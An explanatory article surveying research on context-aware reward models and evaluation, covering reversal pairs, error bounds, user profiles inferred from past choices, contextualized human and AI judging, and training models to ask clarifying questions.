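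Pitis and colleagues made the better answer easy to identify once the context is known, to avoid invalid or ambiguous examples. When they judged 100 examples from each version without seeing the labels, they agreed with 97% of the labels for criteria and 95% for scenarios. The labels therefore seem sound, but the dataset can't show how often real people's preferences reverse, because GPT-4 Turbo invented every reversal.

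Because the pairing gives each prompt two contexts, it also prevents a reward model from inferring the context from the prompt, which was often possible in HH-RLHF.

### Settling the context, then judging the answers

Pitis and colleagues divide the reward model's task into two steps. The first is to identify the context, which either a person states or a model infers from the prompt. The second is to score the answers within that context. The researchers derive an upper bound on the total error from the errors in the two steps.

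In the drug-dose example, suppose the user is a parent. A, the bare figure, is worth 9 points less than B, the plain explanation, so A's true lead is −9. The reward model would predict a lead of −7 if it knew that the user was a parent, and +1 if it knew that the user was a clinician. The prompt doesn't say which, and the model guesses clinician. It therefore predicts +1, and its error is 10 points:

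Total error = |−9 − 1| = 10

Judging wrongly in the right context = |−9 − (−7)| = 2

Inferring the wrong context = |−7 − 1| = 8

To get the general rule, write c for the true context and g for the guessed one. Let d be A's true lead in a context and m the lead that the model predicts. The error is d(c) − m(g). Subtracting and adding m(c), the model's prediction in the true context, changes nothing but splits the error in two:

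d(c) − m(g) = [d(c) − m(c)] + [m(c) − m(g)]

The size of a sum is never greater than the sizes of its parts added together, so:

|d(c) − m(g)| ≤ |d(c) − m(c)| + |m(c) − m(g)|

This is an upper limit because the two errors can partly cancel. If the model would have predicted −11 for a parent, the two errors would be 2 and 12, but the total error would still be 10.

In this example, most of the error comes from the guess. Telling the model that the user is a parent would reduce the error from 10 points to 2 and put B first, without making the model any better at judging answers. A wrong guess adds no error if the model predicts the same lead in both contexts, as it might for a soup recipe.

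A second version of the limit covers prompts that could come from several kinds of user. The model then weights its prediction for each context by how likely it thinks that context is. Writing p for the true share of each context z and q for the model's estimate, the limit becomes:

Error ≤ Σ p(z) × |d(z) − m(z)| + Σ |m(z)| × |p(z) − q(z)|, adding up over every context z

Suppose four in five users are clinicians, which makes A's true average lead −1.0, as calculated earlier. The model thinks that nine in ten are clinicians:

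Predicted average lead of A = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−7) = +0.2

The error is 1.2 points. Of this, 0.4 (0.2 × 2) comes from misestimating what the answers are worth to parents, and 0.8 (1 × 0.1 + 7 × 0.1) comes from misestimating the shares. The model also ranks the wrong answer first. With the correct shares, it would have predicted −0.6 and ranked B first, even though it underestimated the parent's loss.

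With no context, every error is an error of judgment. At the other extreme, a context could state which answer is preferred, which would make judging trivial but inferring the context as hard as answering the prompt. Pitis and colleagues conjecture a smooth trade-off between these extremes. They suggest that labellers' time may be better spent specifying contexts than ranking answers to ambiguous prompts, partly because one context can settle many comparisons.

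Even when the context is recorded, it is hard to measure the size of a strong preference from comparisons. The researchers assume that choices within a context follow the Bradley–Terry model. A lead of −9 would then mean that about 1 labeller in 8,100 chose the bare figure for a parent, and a lead of −7 would mean about 1 in 1,100. A developer would need thousands of labels for this one comparison to tell the two apart. The difference hardly matters if the system knows that the user is a parent, because any negative lead favours B, but it does matter if the system has to choose one answer for everybody, because expected utility depends on the size of the parent's loss.

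### Accuracy with and without the context

Pitis and colleagues tested an existing reward model with 7 billion parameters on the reversal pairs, with and without the context. They then trained it further on about 34,000 comparisons, including one example chosen at random from each training pair in each version and 13,333 ordinary comparisons with generic contexts such as "Overall quality".

| Model | Criteria | Scenarios |
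|---|---|---|
| Original reward model, no context | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| Original reward model, with context | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with context | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70 billion parameters), with context | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| Reward model after further training, with context | 98.5% | 96.2% |

Without the context, a reward model has to favour the same answer in both halves of a pair, so it can't do much better than 50%. Adding a criterion raised accuracy to 86.7% with no extra training. Scenarios helped less, probably because the model had to infer what a student in a nutrition class would want. Further training closed most of that gap. It also raised the accuracy of a smaller, 2-billion-parameter reward model on criteria from 76.1% to 96.8%.

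The 98.5% may partly reflect patterns in GPT-4 Turbo's writing that the model learned in training. The test prompts were new to the model, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote the test examples by the same procedure as the training examples. Multifaceted Bench is a better test of whether the skill carries over, because other researchers created it, using system prompts (standing instructions to a chatbot) as contexts. Accuracy there was 51.6% without the context, 67.9% with it, and 78.7% after training on the reversal pairs.

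### Reward models that neglect the context

A reward model can benefit from context on average and still fail to use it when it matters. Pitis and colleagues tested this with 1,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. They added a context that asked for bad examples and said to rate poor answers higher. Without this context, the original reward model agreed with people's votes 77.6% of the time. If it had followed the instruction perfectly, agreement would have fallen to about 22%, but it fell only to 64.8%.

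After training on reversal pairs, agreement fell from 77.2% to 51.8%, less than halfway to a full reversal. Llama 3 Instruct with 70 billion parameters did better, at 35.2%. The instruction is artificial, since few users want bad answers, but it's a useful check. A model that can't reverse its ordinary judgment when told to may also fail when a user's situation calls for it.

Reward models also make little use of the conversation itself. In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on HH-RLHF and then deleted more and more of the conversation before each answer, starting from the beginning. Accuracy was 72.0% with the whole conversation, 68.5% with nine-tenths of it gone, and 61.8% with only the last 3% remaining.

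This is less serious than it sounds, because the researchers also found that the passages most relevant to judging an answer tended to come near the end, so the last tenth often contained what the model needed. Their other evidence is more troubling, but it comes from a handful of cases. They rewrote parts of conversations by hand so that a good answer no longer fitted, and the model still gave that answer a fairly high score.

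Dou and colleagues then tried to correct the reward model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier piece of text influences the model's calculation. They used a language model to mark the relevant passages, then added two terms to the training loss to increase the reward model's attention to those passages and spread it evenly across them. Average accuracy on four outside tests rose from 58.8% to 60.7%. The effect on chatbots trained with the reward model was larger. For summaries, which depend heavily on the source text, the new method won 62% of comparisons with the standard one and lost 29%.

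In *Mitigating Attention Hacking in Preference-Based Reward Modeling via Interaction Distillation*, Zang, Ning and colleagues (2025) partly blame the architecture. Most reward models read text in one direction, so each word can draw only on the words before it.

The training data may be a more basic cause. *DARM* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models learn to ignore the context when they train on enough comparisons in which it hardly affects which answer is better. If one answer is garbled, for example, a model can pick the other without using the prompt.

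To address this, Liu and colleagues add a term to the training loss that rewards conditional mutual information between the context and the score, which measures how much we could learn about the score from the context if we already knew the answer. This quantity is zero for a model that gives the bare drug figure the same score whoever is asking, and positive for one that scores it differently for clinicians and parents. They report that their method gives more accurate and consistent scores than strong alternatives, on both familiar and unfamiliar data, and leads to better-aligned chatbots.

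A reward model has to learn both to use the context and which way each context should move the score. A model that confused clinicians with parents would be just as sensitive to the context, but it would move the score the wrong way. Reversal pairs teach both, because the model can't fit them without using the context correctly, but somebody has to write them.

### Inferring a profile from past choices

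Writing a new context for every prompt would be tedious, and a user's tastes often apply to many prompts. Pitis and colleagues therefore tested whether one profile could serve as the context for all of a user's prompts.

GPT-4 Turbo wrote 20 profiles of imaginary users and labelled comparisons as each user would. The researchers dropped 4 profiles because their labels changed too often when the answers swapped places, and chose 5 of the rest that differed clearly from one another. They relabelled the whole test set for each of the five. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to reconstruct each profile from a few of that user's choices, and the context-aware reward model used the reconstruction to predict the user's choices on new prompts.

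| Context given to the reward model | Average of five profiles | Profile 3 | Profile 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8% | 31.3% | 53.0% |
| Profile inferred from 2 choices | 63.7% | 55.5% | 57.1% |
| Profile inferred from 8 choices | 69.6% | 66.9% | 60.1% |
| Profile inferred from 32 choices | 76.2% | 76.4% | 60.5% |
| Original profile | 80.3% | 81.5% | 67.2% |

On average, 32 choices gave 85% of the improvement from the original profile, and the researchers conclude that 16 to 32 can be enough. Profile 3, whose user liked creative answers that told a story, benefited most. This preference was contrary to the reward model's defaults, so without a profile the model was wrong more than two-thirds of the time. Profile 5 combined practicality, cultural sensitivity, privacy and humour, and even the original description didn't predict that user's choices well.

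Real people would probably need to make more choices than these simulated users. GPT-4 Turbo created the users, made their choices and inferred their profiles, so it may have recognised patterns it had introduced. The researchers also removed the least consistent users, whereas real labellers often change their answers when asked again.

### Past choices as examples in the prompt

A simpler method skips the written profile and puts the user's past comparisons in the reward model's prompt. The model is meant to infer the user's taste from these examples without changing its weights, an ability called in-context learning. Two papers from 2026 found serious problems with this method.

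Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, trained small reward models this way for simulated users. They then swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the past comparisons, so that the examples described a user with the opposite taste. Yet 85.95% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same.

The models did use the examples. On one benchmark, adding them raised a model's accuracy on its training data from 48.4% to 97.1%, but the same kind of model scored only 53.3% on new comparisons. The researchers suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions a user had asked before. A model could use these to identify the users in its training data and memorise their choices without learning what they liked.

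Their alternative, preference-aligned test-time training, makes a small temporary change to the reward model's weights for each user. For every past comparison, it updates a matrix of weights, W:

W(new) = W(old) + η × v × (k(chosen) − k(rejected))ᵀ

Here k is the model's internal representation of an answer, as a list of numbers, and v is a direction associated with high scores. The number η sets the size of the update, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. After the update, a new answer scores higher if it resembles the ones the user chose and lower if it resembles the ones the user rejected.

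Swapping the labels swaps the two k terms, which reverses the update. Wang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, this exactly reverses the effect of the user's choices on any new comparison. Suppose A leads by 1 point before the model has seen the user's choices, and those choices add 3 points, so A leads by 4. With the labels swapped, the choices would subtract 3 points instead, and A would trail by 2.

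In the experiments, swapping the labels changed 77.8% of the correct predictions, compared with 14.1% for in-context learning. We shouldn't expect 100%, because A may lead by too much for the user's taste to overturn. Accuracy on new comparisons also rose. For the smaller of the two models, with half a billion parameters, it went from 53.3% to 75.4% on one benchmark, from 60.5% to 64.0% on another and from 51.1% to 61.3% on the third. Larger models might use examples in the prompt better, but the researchers didn't test any.

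The second problem is that choices carry little information about how strongly somebody prefers an answer. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) prove that a simple one-layer model can fail to predict a new person's choices correctly, however many examples it receives. Their conclusion that choices alone are not enough seems too strong, since fitting an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to unlimited choices from one person would recover the gaps between scores, at least under their assumptions. The proof is better evidence against the simple model's shortcut.

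Their remedy is still interesting. They also record how long the person takes to decide, since people tend to choose faster when one option is clearly better. In their model of decision-making:

A's lead = ½ × (average choice / average time), counting a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1

If A's lead grows from 2 to 4, its share of choices rises only from 88% to 98%, a change that is hard to detect with few examples. The average decision time falls by more than a third, from 0.19 to 0.12 in the model's units.

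Sun and colleagues tested this on 42 people choosing between pairs of foods, where each person would receive a random item from the pair they chose. With 16 example choices, accuracy for people unlike those in the training data was 63.1% without decision times and 70.5% with them. It's less clear that this would work for AI answers, because decision time would also depend on how long the answers were and how quickly the labeller read. The researchers acknowledge that decision times may be hard to measure reliably.

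### When the context is wrong, private or invented afterwards

All of these methods depend on having the right context, and a guessed context may help little more than none. Pitis and colleagues added contexts to the Chatbot Arena comparisons in two ways. In one, GPT-4 read the prompt and both answers, decided which it preferred and wrote a likely criterion. In the other, it also saw which answer the person had voted for.

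| Context | Agreement with people's votes |
|---|---|
| None | 77.2% |
| Criterion written without seeing the vote | 78.1% |
| Criterion written after seeing the vote | 90.9% |

The guessed criterion added less than one percentage point. This fits the error limit, since the reward model was good at judging within a stated context but didn't have the right context.

Even an accurate stored profile can be the wrong context. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight current AI models on 1,227 pairs of situations. In each pair, the user's stored preference and request stayed the same, but the preference should have guided the answer in only one situation. In one pair, a user who drank only hand-poured, single-origin coffee asked what to order at a market counter. In the second situation, the user had only enough credit for the self-serve urn, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 told the user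 to skip it and visit another coffee shop later.

When the models wrote their own answers, they applied the preference in both situations in 71.0% to 92.0% of the scored pairs. Both answers suited their situations in only 3.6% to 18.3%. The models did better when choosing from four replies, and the best model got 66.4% of pairs right. A stricter instruction increased the share of pairs in which GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, wrote two suitable answers from 17.9% to 26.8%.

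These were chatbots, not reward models, and another language model graded the written answers. But a reward model that rewarded matching the profile would encourage the same mistake. The existing reward model in the memory study already preferred personalised answers far more often than people did. Given a doctor's profile, a reward model might likewise favour technical answers even when the doctor is asking as a worried parent. The context therefore needs to include the user's current situation as well as their lasting tastes.

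Users may not want to reveal the situation behind a preference. "Parent of a two-year-old with epilepsy" would help a reward model judge an answer about a drug dose, but it also discloses a child's medical condition. Inferring a profile from past choices doesn't avoid the problem, because the profile may contain things the user never chose to disclose. Storing the user's choices as changed weights doesn't avoid it either, because the weights are still derived from those choices. Lu and colleagues mention a separate benchmark, CIMemories, that measures whether AI systems disclose stored information inappropriately.

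A developer can reduce the risk by recording no more than the judgment requires, and can use the error limit to decide how much that is. Replacing a detailed context with a broader one adds little error if the preferred answer and its lead stay about the same. "Parent" may be enough to choose between a bare figure and a plain explanation, but it isn't enough to check the dose, which may depend on the child's age.

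Finally, a context may be a justification for a choice that somebody has already made. In the Chatbot Arena test that produced the 90.9% figure, GPT-4 knew the vote when it wrote the criterion, so it could describe a feature of the winning answer. Some of the improvement probably came from finding the voter's real standard and some from restating the label, and the test can't separate the two. Contexts that researchers write for a whole category of prompts can have the same flaw. For one set of dangerous requests in RewardBench, the context favoured answers that refuse, which comes close to stating the correct label.

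A developer could also turn labellers' own comments into contexts. PRISM, for example, collected written feedback on whole conversations, according to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026). Wu's experiment with swapped answers is a reason not to take such comments at face value.

One safeguard is to test each context on comparisons that its writer hasn't seen. A context that states a real standard should predict the labeller's choices there, but one that only describes a winning answer usually won't. Another safeguard is to ask for the context before showing the answers. The labeller can still write "a parent is asking", but can't add "the answer should include the warning about liver damage" just because one of the answers contains it.

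## Evaluators given the user's answers to follow-up questions

If a developer sets the context in advance, everyone who judges the answers can see the same context. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested in *Contextualized Evaluations* whether this makes people agree more often and changes which answers they choose. They wanted to improve comparisons between AI models, not to train a reward model, but their labellers did the same basic job of choosing the better of two answers to a prompt.

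### Context as questions and replies

The researchers write the context as questions an AI system could have asked the user, with the user's replies. For the prompt "Is coffee good for you?", one question might be whether the user has hypertension, and the reply might be yes. Given this exchange, an otherwise reasonable answer that praises coffee's antioxidants looks poor if it ignores blood pressure.

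Follow-up questions can be about the user, such as their expertise, age or location, or about the answer the user wants, such as its length, format or focus. A question belongs in the context only if it is important and different replies would call for different answers.

### How common underspecified prompts are

Malaviya and colleagues sampled 3,580 prompts from five collections used to test AI models, mostly Chatbot Arena (2,500) and AlpacaEval (645). OpenAI's GPT-4o assigned each prompt one or more types.

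| Type of prompt | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs? | 76.2% |
| Closed-ended | What is the capital of France? | 27.5% |
| Subjective | Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century? | 18.7% |
| Incomplete | What is the best team in the league? | 18.3% |
| Ambiguous | What is a transformer? | 1.9% |

The 76% is a poor estimate of how many prompts lack information, because an open-ended prompt can be clear. Malaviya and colleagues then asked three language models whether context would help them give a useful answer. All three answers were yes for 1,881 prompts, or 53%. This standard is still looser than "incomplete", which means the prompt leaves out something essential.

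Other estimates vary as widely. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, found that over half of 5,000 real prompts to a commercial AI assistant lacked critical information. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, used a language model to check four sets of factual questions, and it marked 16–53% as underspecified, depending on the set. The question in their title, for example, doesn't specify which championship, which year or what counts as rich. The model was right only 71–77% of the time on questions with known labels, so mistakes alone might produce a figure as low as 16%.

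Missing details in questions also make AI models look less knowledgeable than they are. When a second language model clarified the underspecified questions, GPT-4o's score on one set rose from 37.0% to 57.3%. The rewriting model had seen the expected answers, so Huang and colleagues treat this result as an upper bound on what clearer questions could achieve.

### Inventing the contexts and checking them

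For each of the 1,881 prompts, Malaviya and colleagues took up to ten questions, each with several possible replies, from one of the three models. They kept only the questions that all three models rated as important, which left about nine per prompt. GPT-4o then chose a consistent set of replies, one for each question.

The researchers had 251 people check the lists for 154 prompts, three per prompt. By majority vote, they found about 76% of the questions important. They judged 90% of the lists of replies realistic, 75% complete and 80% diverse. They therefore rejected about a quarter of the questions that three AI models had unanimously approved, or roughly two per prompt.

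These people checked each question and its possible replies, but not the combination of replies that GPT-4o picked. For someone making their first pumpkin pie, "vegan", "12 or more servings" and "under an hour" are all plausible replies, but few people may want all three at once.

### Three conditions and 2,700 ratings

The researchers compared three pairs of similarly ranked AI models from 2024 under three conditions:

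- With no context, the models answered the prompt alone, and labellers saw only the prompt and the two answers.
- With context for the judges, the models still answered the prompt alone, but labellers also saw the user's replies.
- With context for both, the models received the replies before answering, and labellers saw the same replies.

Three labellers judged each of 100 comparisons for every pair of models in every condition, for a total of 2,700 ratings. They could declare a tie. Five AI judges did the same for all 1,881 prompts, and no model judged its own answers.

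Adding context also changed the labellers' task. Instead of going straight to an overall preference, they first went through the follow-up questions one by one and recorded whether each answer fitted the user's reply. This checklist could have raised agreement by itself, much as detailed guidelines did in hate speech labelling.

| Models compared | Judges | No context | Context for judges | Context for both |
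|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 70.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| | AI | 68.0% | 78.3% | 74.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 | People | 66.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% |
| | AI | 64.0% | 74.6% | 74.9% |
| Gemma 2 and Jamba 1.5 | People | 71.3% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| | AI | 73.2% | 81.0% | 75.9% |

Agreement among people rose by about 3 to 9 points, but only the largest gain, for Claude and Llama with context for both, was statistically significant. Agreement among AI judges rose by about 3 to 11 points, and all of these gains were significant, partly because the AI judges evaluated far more comparisons.

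The percentages make agreement look higher than it is because they measure the average share of votes that match the majority. For three labellers, a unanimous vote counts as 100%, a 2–1 split as 67%, and one vote each for A, B and a tie as 33%. Three people choosing at random would score 63% if they used all three options equally often, and 75% if they never chose a tie. People's agreement was within that range without context and exceeded it only once with context. A gain of 3 to 9 points means that about 8 to 26 more votes matched the majority in every 100 comparisons.

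Labellers agreed more often, 77–83% of the time, when one answer fitted more of the user's replies than the other. These comparisons were probably easier to begin with. Malaviya and colleagues report gains of 9 to 15 points for this group, but their baseline is identical to the AI judges', so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

### Judging with context and answering with it

The next table shows the share of comparisons that each model won by majority vote. The remaining comparisons were ties. The researchers left out comparisons with no majority.

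| Models compared | Judges | No context | Context for judges | Context for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o – Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 40% – 49% | 41% – 51% | 53% – 33% |
| | AI | 39% – 53% | 54% – 46% | 68% – 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet – Llama 3.1 | People | 59% – 38% | 46% – 36% | 56% – 24% |
| | AI | 47% – 47% | 45% – 55% | 75% – 24% |
| Gemma 2 – Jamba 1.5 | People | 39% – 54% | 37% – 50% | 49% – 34% |
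| | AI | 55% – 39% | 47% – 53% | 64% – 36% |

Labellers preferred Gemini to GPT-4o when neither they nor the models had the user's answers to follow-up questions. Giving those answers to the labellers alone hardly changed the result. When the models also had them and wrote new responses, labellers preferred GPT-4o. This reversal mainly shows that GPT-4o was better at using the user's answers. Because the responses changed too, labellers weren't reversing their judgement of the same pair.

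The reversal also started from a near tie. The percentages correspond to about 33 wins against 40 without context, and 48 against 30 with context for both. The initial lead of 7 wins in 73 decided comparisons could easily be luck.

In all three pairs, the labellers' overall favourite stayed the same when only they had the context. Individual labels may still have flipped in both directions and cancelled out, as they did between experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref. Malaviya and colleagues don't report how many labels flipped.

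When only the AI judges received the context, they changed their favourite in all three pairs, though Claude and Llama had been almost level without it. The judges' instructions help to explain this, since the researchers told them to choose the answer that incorporated more of the user's replies and was the most relevant and complete. Human judges filled in a similar checklist but could weigh it however they liked. The AI judges also almost stopped declaring ties, probably because one answer usually fitted at least one more reply than the other did.

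Other AI judges have been much less responsive. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 AI judges of safety and found that they seldom changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with their existing assumptions. A request for a shorter answer doesn't conflict with any such assumption, so it is probably easier for an AI judge to follow.

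### Fewer judgments based on style

Labellers and AI judges also had to justify each choice in writing. GPT-4o sorted these justifications into surface criteria, such as tone, length and formatting, and content criteria, such as correctness and relevance. Providing context reduced the share of justifications based on surface criteria by 5 to 7 percentage points.

Some of this shift follows from the design. "Fits the context" counted as a content criterion, and evaluators could only give that reason when they had a context. The AI judges were also told to mention which parts of the context the better answer had used. The two categories also overlap once the user has stated a preference about style. If the user asks for a short list, an evaluator who chooses the shorter answer is judging whether it meets the user's needs.

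Labellers in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 often disagree over length, which could come from missing context or from differences in taste. The shift of 5 to 7 points still suggests that missing context explains some of these disagreements, but lasting differences in taste could explain many of them.

### Whom default answers suit

When a prompt leaves out the context, an AI system usually answers anyway and has to assume something about the user. To find out what GPT-4o assumed, Malaviya and colleagues chose 12 attributes, such as expertise, age and culture. For each, they collected up to 1,000 prompts where the attribute mattered but the prompt didn't reveal it. GPT-4o answered them, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rated from 1 to 5 how relevant each answer would be to different users, such as beginners and experts.

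GPT-4o's default answers suited people with a basic understanding of the topic better than they suited experts. They also seemed to suit Western users, people with middle or high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults. The researchers compared Gemini's ratings with people's for three attributes, using 25 prompts for each. The correlation was 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and 0.28 for income, so the finding about income is the least certain.

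When the prompt stated the user's attribute and GPT-4o adapted its answers to it, the model still served some kinds of user better than others, especially when they differed in age, gender or preferred answer length.

More recent work supports a Western default, with exceptions. *LUCid* (2026) reports that models mostly gave American or Western answers to questions that depended on location, without pointing out that the location was missing. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) reports that the default for questions about laws and public services depends on the language of the prompt. Prompts in Chinese usually led to answers based on China's rules, while prompts in English led to answers based on American rules, comparisons between countries or general explanations. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) found that default metaphors for time and death leaned towards American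 ones, but those for success were sometimes closer to another culture's.

Labels collected without context could reinforce such defaults. Most of Malaviya and colleagues' labellers came from the United States and Britain, and a labeller who imagines a user like themselves may not notice that an answer assumes American law. A reward model would then learn to score that answer highly for all users.

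### A study in which context increased disagreement

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019), labellers read two sentences and used a slider to rate how likely the second was to be true if the first was. For example, if a woman is on a beach, she is certainly outside but may or may not have brown hair.

The researchers took 100 pairs of sentences from each of five datasets and had 50 people rate each pair. After removing unreliable labellers and pairs with too few usable ratings, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings. For each pair, they tested whether one bell curve or a mixture of several better predicted ratings they had held back. If disagreement were only noise around a correct answer, one curve should be enough. It was for most pairs, but about 20% had a substantial second cluster of ratings. Averaging the ratings for such a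 pair would produce a label between the two clusters, where few people's ratings fell.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suspected that people were filling in missing details differently, so they ran a second experiment that varied how much context labellers saw. They took sentences from Wikipedia and replaced one word in each with a related one, such as "boating" with "picnicking". Some labellers saw only the two words, some saw both sentences, and some saw the original sentence inside its full paragraph.

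| What labellers saw | Variance of ratings | Benefit of allowing several clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Two words | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Two sentences | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| A paragraph and a sentence | 0.56 | 0.22 |

Labellers disagreed more as they saw more text. The last column shows how much better a mixture of curves predicted the held-back ratings than a single curve did. This advantage roughly doubled between words and sentences, but the small difference between sentences and paragraphs wasn't significant. The paragraphs may therefore have made ratings more scattered without dividing labellers into clearer groups. Longer texts take more effort to read, which could by itself scatter the ratings, and the researchers call the experiment exploratory.

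They suggest that people share a default reading of a single word, and that a longer text gives them more to interpret. In the boating example, labellers agreed that going boating neither implies picnicking nor rules it out. After reading a paragraph about how people used a particular canal, most thought picnicking was ruled out, but a smaller group remained neutral.

### Why both results can be true

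Context reduces disagreement between labellers when it settles the point they differ on. Malaviya and colleagues chose their questions for this purpose, requiring that different replies call for different answers, and had labellers apply each reply in turn. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski instead used the text surrounding each sentence, without selecting it to settle the inference.

The same thing could happen in the drug-dose example. If labellers who disagree learn that the user is a parent, most will choose the plain explanation. Learning a second true and relevant fact, that the parent is a nurse, may split them again, because some will think of the nurse's training and others of the worried parent.

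General facts about a person may not help much either. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, telling language models a writer's demographic details only slightly improved their guesses about the writer's emotions. A developer should therefore start with what labellers disagree about and look for a fact that would settle it. Malaviya and colleagues didn't vary the number of questions, so one or two well-chosen answers might have worked as well as nine.

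The two studies also conflict less than their headlines suggest. Labellers with context still disagreed often in the 2,700 ratings. One study measured disagreement by votes, and the other by the spread of ratings on a slider.

### What follows for labels collected without context

Adding an invented context to an existing label could make the label wrong, because the labeller may have pictured a different user. The developer needs to show labellers the context and collect new labels. Malaviya and colleagues paid $1.75 per example and allowed seven minutes for each, so it makes sense to begin with prompts where the missing information could change the labeller's choice.

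Collecting new labels may also require new candidate answers. Two answers written without context may both suit the same default user, so an expert who sees a different user's context can only label which one fits that user less badly. If a developer wants labels for training a reward model on context, at least some of the candidate answers should respond to that context.

Labels made without context may be most misleading for highly vulnerable users. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) used an AI judge to score the safety of health and financial advice from 1 to 7. The judge gave typical answers a 5 without information about the user, and a 3 when it scored the same answers for highly vulnerable users. Adding up to five facts about the user to the prompt improved the answers but left a gap of about one point. Professionals wrote the user profiles, but the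 researchers didn't check the judge's scores against those of human experts.

### What remains unknown about invented contexts

A context can be plausible but rare. If four in five users are clinicians but a language model generates equal numbers of clinicians and parents, the labels will give parents too much weight. A reward model that has to choose one answer for everyone can then rank the wrong answer first, as in the earlier error calculation.

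Language models do not estimate these shares reliably. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared simulated survey answers with real ones and found that no model predicted individuals better than the best simple statistical method. In a test of choosing which group to target, the models exaggerated the differences between groups by a factor of two to four. Invented contexts might similarly exaggerate the differences between experts and beginners, or between Western and Eastern users.

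Simulated users also tend to be too helpful. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports a large gap between how real people and 24 simulators behave in coding and writing tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated customers were more polite than real ones and gave more specific information. Few real users would give nine clear facts about themselves, so labellers may find it easier to agree about a simulated user than about a real one.

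Malaviya and colleagues also didn't ask anyone to judge answers to prompts that person had written, so we don't know whether a real user who gave the same replies to the follow-up questions would have made the same choice as the labellers. If the real user were asked, researchers at least wouldn't have to invent the replies.

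## Training models to ask the user a clarifying question

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) examined logs of real conversations and found that AI assistants rarely asked for clarification, so users had to correct misunderstandings themselves. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) still describes such questions as rare in practice.

### Why labels on single replies discourage questions

Labellers usually read a conversation and compare only candidates for the next reply. The benefit of a clarifying question comes later, in turns the labeller never sees. A direct answer looks complete, especially if it fits the labeller's guess about the user.

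In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that this is why chatbots guess. In May 2024 they asked three chatbots who the highest-paid football player was. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet named soccer players, Gemini named an American football quarterback, and none asked which sport the user meant.

The same thing would happen in the drug-dose example if a third candidate reply were the question "Are you a clinician or a parent?" Suppose each labeller ranks the answer that suits the person they pictured first, the question second and the other answer last. Four in five picture a clinician, so A, the bare figure, beats the question 80% of the time. The average win rates against the other two replies are 80% for A, 50% for the question and 20% for B, the plain explanation. Training would put A first, although only the question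 would let everybody get the right answer.

Some evidence suggests that training on preferences makes models ask fewer questions. *STaR-GATE* (2024) cites earlier research in which RLHF was associated with fewer follow-up questions.

AI judges seem to share the bias. In their study of diverging preferences, Zhang and colleagues collected replies to underspecified prompts and had an AI judge score each one out of 10. Replies that answered several interpretations averaged 8.48, and replies that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. Some of this gap could reflect quality, since the replies differed in other ways too. On WildBench, the clarifying question scored lower on five of six prompts, which is a tiny sample. But any such bias matters because developers use AI judges both to label data and to rank models, so teaching a model to ask clarifying questions may lower its benchmark score.

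### Judging the conversation after the user replies

Zhang, Knox and Choi propose that labellers continue the conversation before judging it. Each labeller would answer the model's clarifying question as the user they have in mind, read the model's next response, and say whether it was the one they expected.

In their experiments, language models played the users. The prompts were short factual questions that people had typed into Google, many of which have several acceptable answers because people read them differently. The training worked as follows:

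1. GPT-4 wrote clarifying questions for 8,000 training examples, given the possible answers to each prompt. A smaller model learned to ask by imitating them.
2. For each of about 64,600 further prompts, the smaller model wrote six candidate questions, and a model trained to answer directly gave one answer.
3. Each acceptable answer stood for one simulated user who wanted that answer. Another model wrote that user's reply to each candidate question.
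4. An answering model read the prompt, the question and the reply, and gave a final answer.
5. Each question's score was the share of simulated users who got the answer they wanted. The direct answer's score was the share of users it happened to suit. If the two tied, the direct answer won.
6. The researchers turned these scores into pairs of preferred and rejected replies and trained the model on them with direct preference optimisation.

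This procedure would reverse the ranking in the drug-dose example. Labellers who pictured a parent would reply "parent" and get B, and the rest would reply "clinician" and get A. Asking the question would satisfy all of them, compared with 80% for A and 20% for B.

The researchers tested three small models on 1,960 new prompts, of which 788 had one answer and 1,172 were ambiguous, with 3.7 answers on average. GPT-4 played the users this time, so that the models couldn't benefit from quirks of the simulator they had trained with. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which are higher when a system finds more of the expected answers and lower when it gives others.

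| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, by imitation only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, trained with a standard reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, trained on outcomes after the reply | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
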